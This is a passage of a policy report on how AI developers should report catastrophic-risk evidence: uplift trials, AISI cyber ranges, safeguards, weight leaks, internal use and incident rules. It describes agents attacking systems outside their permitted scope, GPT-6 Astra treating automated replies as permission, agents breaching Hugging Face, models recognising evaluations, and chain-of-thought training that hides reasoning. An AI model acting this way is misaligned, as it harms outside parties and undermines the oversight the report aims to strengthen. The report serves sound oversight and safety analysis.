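Exaggerating the risk would do harm, because safeguards also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It still blocked work that could be used for both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology.

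The main evidence on the other side comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), an experiment with computer-based biology tasks. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. On one set of tasks requiring long answers about virology, people with AI did no better than those without.

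This experiment shows that models can help novices with the thinking part of biology, but it doesn't rebut the objection about manual skill. Better replies are that the laboratory trial was too small to exclude a doubling, that people with AI got further through the steps, and that not every attacker is a novice. Trained people can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggested this as one reason AI has helped researchers in other studies more than it helped the novices in theirs.

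The sceptics are probably right that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but their case is much weaker for later models and for people with scientific training. A developer should say whether its evidence comes from on-screen tests or laboratory work, and should not present a high score on written questions as proof that people could complete the physical work.

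### A simulated attack on a company network

For cyberattacks, testers can let the model work alone and count how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones for such tests. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

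Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

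It would be easy to conclude that Mythos Preview had become twice as good within a month. But ten attempts are very few, so the exact 95 per cent intervals are wide:

| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

If the model's true success rate were at the lower limit of the April interval, it would complete three or more of ten attempts only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the rate were at the upper limit, the model would complete three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The April and May intervals overlap between 26 and 65 per cent, so one underlying rate could explain both results.

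A report should also compare the results directly, because two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, shows that a gap of three or more would appear about 37 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

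Other evidence suggests that the newer version really was better. It completed 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the April version had not completed. AISI's post doesn't give the number of attempts the April version made. Even if it made ten, a change from none to three could arise by chance about one time in five. Both results favor the newer version, but a developer would still be wrong to report that the success rate had doubled.

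The April result already showed a serious capability. If the true success rate were only 7 per cent, about the lowest rate consistent with the data, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have roughly a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

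AISI also pointed out that a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what the best AI can do. If a report gave only the name "Mythos Preview", readers wouldn't know which result applied to the model in use. Developers should identify the exact version tested, say how the released version differs, and repeat the important tests if the difference could affect the result.

### How hard the testers tried

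A model can look safe because testers did too little to draw out its abilities, a process known as elicitation. One limit on elicitation is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and the model's results were still improving when it reached that limit. The 3 in 10 result therefore measures performance only under that limit, and an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

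In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with older ones. The set included six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. With this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. A developer that had tested only with the limit could have reported a weakness that an attacker could overcome by paying for more tokens.

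Safety training can also hide a capability. A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. For one test in the Opus 5.5 system card, on covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a version of the model with reduced safety training. Developers should test capability on a version like this and then test the safeguards separately on the version they plan to release.

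To let outsiders judge the testing effort, a report should include the token budget, the time and tools allowed, the testers' expertise, and whether refusals were active. It should also state whether scores were still rising when testing ended. Rising scores show that the testers stopped too early, while scores that stay flat as the budget grows are fairly good evidence that they found the model's limit, at least with the tools they had.

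### Deciding whether a model crosses a threshold

Developers use test results to judge whether a model has reached one of their capability thresholds. A finding that it has is easier to support, because a few clear demonstrations can show that the model is able to do something. To support a finding that it hasn't, the developer has to argue that nobody would succeed with more effort or a better method. OpenAI's finding for Astra and Anthropic's for Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, show the difference.

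OpenAI found that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber risk in its framework. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had earlier described the level below, "High", as including models that can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions.

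Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built a full attack on a well-defended browser and gained complete control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

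This evidence is strong because the experts could see whether the attacks worked. The threshold still leaves room for judgement, since OpenAI described a browser and an operating system but did not say how many systems count as "many". That doubt matters little here because OpenAI chose the more cautious answer. OpenAI had also published its concern in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level and more than three weeks before it made the designation.

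Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Its main reason was a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. The two models' test results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic argued that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

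A comparison like this saves work and is reasonable if the earlier finding was sound. But a series of small improvements can cross a threshold even though no single model differs much from the one before. The starting point was already uncertain, because in June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than its judgements on earlier models. To let outsiders check the finding, each new system card should list the disqualifying weaknesses, give the results for both models, and state how much improvement would change the finding.

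Readers also need to check whether the threshold has changed. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 once concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the revised wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, because a model could give such a team a lot of help without replacing a world-leading specialist. A developer that changes a threshold should apply the old and new wording to the same model and publish both results.

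For cyber risk, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every test in the system card. Anthropic had previously described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models for cyber tasks. It also reported seeing no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, but an outsider would want to know what it would have counted as an indication. OpenAI's two conditions at least let readers compare the evidence with the definition, though readers still can't rank the two companies' models, because the companies use different tests and thresholds.

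Outside testing can help, but only for the risks it covers. Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR among the external evaluators. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to examine whether the model dramatically speeds up AI research, and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Its work therefore doesn't support the finding on biological weapons. For each risk, a system card should list who outside the company tested the model and which conclusion they checked.

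### Testing the safeguards

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that block them, watch for suspicious accounts, and limit some capabilities to people whose identities they have checked. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified security professionals broader access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

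Developers should test and report on each layer of protection separately, because one may hide the weakness of another. Anthropic once tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that protect its public service. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The public service may still be safe, but it depends heavily on those safeguards. Customers and officials should know this, especially after Anthropic left its biological classifiers off for contractors.

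OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring may stop someone who gets past the refusals. The most important figure is therefore how often a persistent attacker gets useful help from the whole system before the company notices.

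Developers should publish that figure along with the attackers' skill, the time they had and the number of separate attempts. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (an especially serious way around the safeguards) for Opus 5.5's cyber protections. This is another result of zero, and how informative it is depends on how long and how well people searched.

Safeguards can also change after a model is released. After Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filters in August, the description published with the model no longer matched the service. An 85 per cent cut in blocked requests would be harmless if nearly all the requests no longer blocked were innocent. To show that, a developer should report the share of harmful test requests that the filters missed before and after the change, as well as the reduction in false alarms.

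### Residual risk and the decision

Residual risk depends on how likely attackers are to succeed and how likely safeguards are to fail. Developers usually describe it in words such as "low", which leaves readers to guess how they combined these factors. Even a rough calculation can show which assumptions affect the result.

Return to the hospital attack and suppose, with invented figures, that 200 criminal groups a year try it. Without the model, 1 per cent of them succeed. With the model's full help, 3 per cent do. If the safeguards deny that help to 90 per cent of the groups, 180 groups still succeed at the 1 per cent rate and 20 at the 3 per cent rate. Small changes to the safeguards then have large effects:

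| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 2.0 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of groups | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Safeguards stop 70% of groups | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Safeguards stop 90%, but are off for one month | 2.7 | 0.7 |

If the safeguards stopped 70 per cent of the groups instead of 90, the added risk would triple. One month without safeguards would raise the year's added risk by three quarters, if the attacks were spread evenly. So a developer that reports a 90 per cent success rate in testing should also report how much of the time, and for which users, the safeguards were running.

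Nobody knows the number of attackers, so a precise estimate of the total risk would give false confidence. Developers can still publish a range for each input and say whether it comes from tests or judgement. They should also account for the upper end of the range consistent with their test results. If a trial's central estimate is a 1.4-fold uplift but the trial cannot rule out a 2.6-fold uplift, a calculation that uses only 1.4 may understate the danger.

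The last step is to explain the decision. For Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then decided that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It also temporarily accepted more false alarms from its cyber classifiers to get a wider safety margin. Both companies explained what they had done, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise a risk without a stated level of acceptable risk.

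A developer should name the people or committee that approved the release, record any serious disagreement, and list the evidence that would make it restrict or withdraw the model. For the hospital case, it might commit to suspending access to the model's network-attack capabilities if testers get past all the safeguards in more than 5 per cent of attempts, or if investigators link the model to a real attack. The EU code already requires signatories to describe such conditions. Specific conditions like these would let officials and customers tell when the developer should act, even if it was reluctant.

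## Reporting the risk of accidental release

To report the risk of accidental release, developers have to examine their own operations, including the models they run only internally. For each way an accident could happen, they should give the evidence that it is unlikely and say whether they could undo it.

| Route | Evidence that the risk is low | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or exposed weights | Few people or partners can copy the complete weights, and staged thefts fail | No |
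| A capability that tests missed | Scores stopped rising as testers added time and money, and tests continue after release | Partly, if the model runs on the developer's servers; no, if the weights are public |
| Missing or broken safeguards | Regular test requests show that filters are running for every product and group of users | Yes for new requests; no for answers already given |
| An agent outside its test environment | The agent cannot reach outside systems, and staff can stop it quickly | Staff can stop the agent but may not be able to repair the damage |
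| An accident in an ill-equipped laboratory | Users with high-risk access have trained staff and suitable containment | The developer can end access but cannot recall an escaped organism |

### Leaked or exposed weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files directly between their computers. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. LLaMA was much weaker than today's models, so the leak matters mainly because it showed how quickly a developer can lose control of a model's weights.

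Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognise its own model. Watermarks can help trace a leak but can't recover the leaked copies.

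Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. A developer should therefore report how many partners hold complete copies and how many of its own staff can make one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can train away the model's safety measures. It also notes that Anthropic's security standard in February 2026 did not cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. An admission like that is more useful to officials than a general claim of strong security.

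Limits on outgoing data are good evidence because readers can check the arithmetic. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the network allows no more than 50 gigabytes out a day, copying them would take at least 40 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building, so the report should cover physical access too.

### Capabilities that testing missed

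A capability can stay hidden until someone builds a hard enough test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, also succeeded in every run it completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models did their own security research and devised new techniques, which AISI had not seen them do on its earlier networks.

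OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber risk. The model's median time to break in was 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have counted at least half of the successful break-ins as failures.

AISI called its results a minimum measure of what the models can do, but it also listed conditions that made the attack easier. It had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A developer that claims a model lacks a capability should likewise list what may have made its test too hard or too easy.

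A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. One way to reduce this risk in an open model is to remove dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this on protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that fine-tuning (further training on new data) might undo the protection. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore report what the model could do after a capable outsider fine-tuned it.

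### Safeguards that were missing or broken

Safeguards are getting harder to defeat. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen about fortyfold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. But this measure can't detect when a filter isn't running, as happened with Anthropic's filters for its contractors.

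To detect filter outages, a developer can send harmless test requests that its filters should block, using every product and type of account. Daily tests should reveal a complete outage within about a day. The report should give the number of outages, the length of the longest one, and the share of traffic the tests cover. A filter that fails only for some languages or file types could still go unnoticed, so the test requests need to vary.

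Training errors can also damage a safeguard. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff or monitoring software can check it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for what its chain of thought says, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Delaney and colleagues record that Anthropic made this kind of mistake at least twice, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that the company was unsure how much it had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. A company may have to retrain the model to undo such an error, whereas it can switch a filter back on in minutes.

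### Agents outside their test environment

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Several attacked real systems during tests in 2026. AISI found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its own test in 10 of 122 runs, and it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI noted that AISI had given the agents live internet access without telling them explicitly how they could use it. A report should therefore state what an agent could reach, what its instructions allowed, and how quickly staff could stop it.

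Simulations let testers study this behaviour without endangering anyone, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. AISI's simulation of September 2026 is a good example, and a developer could report its main result like this:

Three models worked on difficult hacking tasks in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and no access to real systems. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The models may behave differently if they suspect they are in a simulation.

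In a supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the percentages but not the number of runs, which a developer should report. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages, GPT-6 Astra would have attacked in 14 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3. The 95 per cent intervals would then be 17 to 44 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 1 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

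The instructions had a large effect on the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's testing before the release, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they explicitly ruled it out. The 12 per cent rate is also well below 29.2 per cent. A developer that published both figures would need to explain any differences in the model version, the tasks or the definition of an attack.

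Other conditions matter too. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something more extreme. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The classifiers were off, so the test measured what the model tends to do and can't show how often an attack would get past the protections on the public service.

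OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may behave well in ordinary coding work and badly when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem. A developer that published only its own result would give readers too favourable a picture.

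A low rate of misbehaviour is also weak evidence if the model recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Developers should publish how often the model mentions being evaluated alongside the rate of misbehaviour.

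### Accidents in well-meaning laboratories

A small company that wants to develop a vaccine might ask a model to help it grow a dangerous virus. Even if the model's instructions are correct, the virus could infect a worker because the company has poor containment equipment and nobody with biosafety training. This could happen even if no weights leaked, no filter failed and everyone involved meant well.

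*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that policymakers and researchers neglect accidents like this because they concentrate on deliberate attacks. It notes that laboratory accidents are a persistent source of harm in both weapons programmes and legitimate research. It adds that AI lets more people attempt advanced biological work, and may help that work spread to hobbyists, new companies and under-resourced laboratories that operate outside or at the edge of the usual safety rules.

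State law supports the claim that accidental release is neglected. The states' shared definition of catastrophic risk covers expert help with a biological weapon, but probably not a vaccine project that goes wrong. A developer that wrote its report only to satisfy the states could leave accidents out. The EU code, by contrast, names both accidents and attacks in its category for biological risk.

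Developers have good reasons to give attacks priority over accidents. Even according to the agenda, laboratory accidents usually do less harm than deliberate misuse. A model might also prevent accidents by spotting a mistake in a plan. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not make novices more likely to complete the core laboratory work, so it may not produce many new virologists soon. But the trial provides little evidence about the agenda's main concern, trained scientists who lack proper equipment.

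A few poorly equipped laboratories could add a lot of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 well-run laboratories each have a 0.2 per cent chance a year of letting a virus escape. Together they would average 0.2 escapes a year. If AI helps 50 more laboratories start similar work, and each has a 1 per cent chance, the average rises to 0.7 escapes a year, three and a half times as many.

The agenda proposes four measures:

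1. Require proof of good biosafety practice before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological capabilities.
2. Set up a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, building on existing laboratory reporting.
3. Have insurers, grant-makers and investors check biosafety standards.
4. Set containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

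Developers can act on the first measure by themselves. In a risk report, they could give the share of high-risk accounts whose laboratories have shown such proof. They could also test how often the model notices that a plan lacks suitable containment and advises the user to stop. But getting a certificate takes time and money, so the rule could exclude careful scientists at poorer institutions. Developers could reduce that harm by asking for proof only when a request involves dangerous organisms.

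### What to disclose about internal use

Accidents with internal models are especially hard for outsiders to see. The states require summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk but leave most of the content to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to include. It covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining important systems, even if the public can use the same model. It also considers the burden each type of disclosure would place on the developer.

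| Category | What to disclose | Cost to the developer | How to limit the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model is related to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software work; its share of the computing power used to run models internally; where it is much more capable than public models | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to move faster; tests take effort | Tell regulators first and the public later; publish broad figures; retest after major updates or every 90 days |
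| Usage | Its tasks; how long it works without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Reveals valuable working methods; high autonomy may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; how testers tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily staff can monitor the model | Details could help an attacker or a misaligned model; weak results are embarrassing | Publish general methods and share sensitive details through secure channels |
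| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; worrying behaviour the company watches for and its planned response; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Exposes poor management; may discourage self-criticism; rivals may use a weak company to excuse themselves | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures: the behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond, the model's capabilities compared with public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that experts review. A company can answer the first three with general descriptions. The fourth is a number, so it is easier to track from one report to the next, but a high share may not mean proper review if one expert approves hundreds of changes a day.

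They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because a company may use a model internally for months without releasing anything. The report would be due after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Outsiders can't easily check the answers, which is an obvious weakness of the proposal. Charnock and colleagues accept this but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record. Officials could compare a confidential report with the framework, but this is weak reassurance because a company could understate a model's abilities in both. The proposal doesn't estimate how much staff time the reports would take, but Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up the process.

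### When a more capable model enters internal use

Delaney and colleagues would require a risk report whenever a developer starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They consider two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who abuses their access. For each threat, the developer would report on means, motive and opportunity. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) also compares the two, because both already have authorised access they could misuse.

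| Factor | Misbehaving model | Malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at research, software and hacking; ability to recognise tests and hide its reasoning | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to have an unwatched chance to do harm; cheating on tasks; signs of deception inside the model; past misbehaviour | Background checks; security violations; how the company identifies and handles worrying behaviour |
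| Opportunity | Tasks and permissions; human review; how often monitors miss planted misbehaviour; attempts to defeat all the controls | Number of people with each type of access; logging; approval by more than one person; security tests |

The developer uses this evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm to weaken as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity depend on controls that testers keep trying to defeat. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access could have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure in a model that may behave well only during tests.

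Three questions determine when a report is due:

1. Is the system riskier than any the developer has released? It could be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
2. If so, has any of the three factors become worse since the last report, or has there been a serious, unexpected incident? The developer then has 14 days to update its safety case.
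3. If neither has happened, have three months passed? The developer then sends a routine report, which can mostly confirm the earlier one.

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Under the 14-day rule, a report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. With a deadline of three months after internal use began, it would have been due in late May. Even the 14-day rule would still let staff use the model for two weeks before officials hear about it.

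Delaney and colleagues also want each report to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, state its uncertainties and explain any missing evidence. They would put details about insiders in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could use them.

The means, motive and opportunity framework fits deliberate acts but has an important gap for accidental release, because an engineer who leaves model weights on an open server has no motive. It does cover security violations by staff, whether or not they meant harm, but it excludes harm from a model's own mistakes, such as writing faulty code because a task is too hard for it. A developer should add a fourth heading, "error", for wrong settings, missing filters, and mistakes by models or staff.

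### A sample entry

OpenAI's system card for Astra usefully describes its safeguards for internal use. The company encrypted the model's saved versions, tested its behaviour before wider use, and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it. The company also paused work that didn't meet the new rules. The card gives no figures for how well these measures worked. The entry below includes such figures for an invented model.

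| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Model K, version 2, in internal use since 3 May. It writes and tests research code, about 50,000 runs a month, for up to nine hours without human direction. |
| Difference from public model | It completed 14 of 20 long hacking tasks; the public model completed 6. |
| Access | 640 staff can use it. Five can copy the weights, each with a second person's approval. No partner has a copy. |
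| Means | It could probably exploit flaws in some company systems. |
| Motive | It took unauthorised action in 4 of 1,000 tests that offered an apparent chance to do so unseen. It mentioned being tested in 310. |
| Opportunity | It has no internet access. Monitors caught 188 of 200 planted violations. Staff took a median of 6 minutes to stop a run, and at most 41. |
| Error | A wrong setting turned off monitoring for three hours on 11 June. A daily check found it. |
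| Reversal | The company can stop all use within 15 minutes. It cannot recall stolen weights. |
| Strongest objection | The model may behave worse when it does not suspect a test. |
| Decision | The research director approved continued use without internet access. A miss rate above 10 per cent would suspend runs longer than one hour. |

Readers can use these figures to make a rough estimate of how many runs with unauthorised actions would go undetected. If the model misbehaved in real work as often as in the tests, it would take unauthorised action in about 200 runs a month. The monitors missed 6 per cent of planted violations, so about 12 of those runs would go undetected. Using the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals for both rates, about 50 would.

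The estimate may be too high, because ordinary work seldom offers such an obvious opportunity for a violation, or too low, because the model may have recognised many of the tests. Either way, the company shouldn't give the model internet access based on a 99.6 per cent success rate. It should first look at what the monitors missed and find out whether any of those 12 violations could have exposed the weights.

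## Reporting an incident after it happens

A developer that discovers a serious incident has to act before it knows exactly what happened. It must stop the harm, keep the evidence, and decide within days or even hours whom to tell. The work has seven steps, some of which overlap:

1. Detect the event. Record when it began, when the first alert came and when staff understood the alert, because these dates can be weeks apart.
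2. Contain it. Stop the model, cancel any stolen passwords and preserve the logs.
3. Decide whether it is reportable. Check each law's definition separately and write down the reasons, especially for a decision not to report.
4. Notify the authorities. Send what staff know by the deadline and mark anything uncertain.
5. Warn the people affected. They may be able to limit the damage, so they shouldn't have to wait for the official report.
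6. Amend the report as the facts change. Date each correction and keep the earlier version.
7. Publish the findings, including any limits on what the investigators could examine.

State AI laws mainly cover deciding whether to report an incident and notifying the authorities. California's act doesn't require a developer to warn victims, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

### What counts as a reportable incident

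California calls a reportable incident a "critical safety incident". The act, in AGORA's copy, recognises four kinds:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means copying data out of the company's systems.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
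- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Developers therefore don't have to file an incident report with California when model weights are stolen unless the theft leads to an injury. Even if a thief copied the most dangerous model in the state, that injury, and so the duty to report, could come months later.

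A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a thief stole a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital, the danger would be imminent, but the rule would not clearly apply because the theft had not yet injured anyone, though a sensible developer would still call the police.

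According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so weight theft without injury doesn't count there either. It does count under the EU code, which treats weight theft as a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Rules | Does weight theft without injury count? | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
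|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | 15 days; 24 hours if a critical safety incident puts life in imminent danger | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | No | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, as Governor Hochul's office described it |
| EU code | Yes | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

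Illinois developers should take their deadline from the enacted text and not assume that it matches California's.

After the first report, the EU code also requires a developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to.

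### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks so it could measure the models' full ability. One of the models was not yet public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
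| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI contacts it to ask whether OpenAI is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own internal systems and starts cancelling stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that its own agents were the attackers |
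| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent analysis |

The exchanges between OpenAI and Hugging Face show why a developer should contact possible victims early. OpenAI solved the case only when it approached Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, a week after the attack had ended (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack by itself and reported it to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

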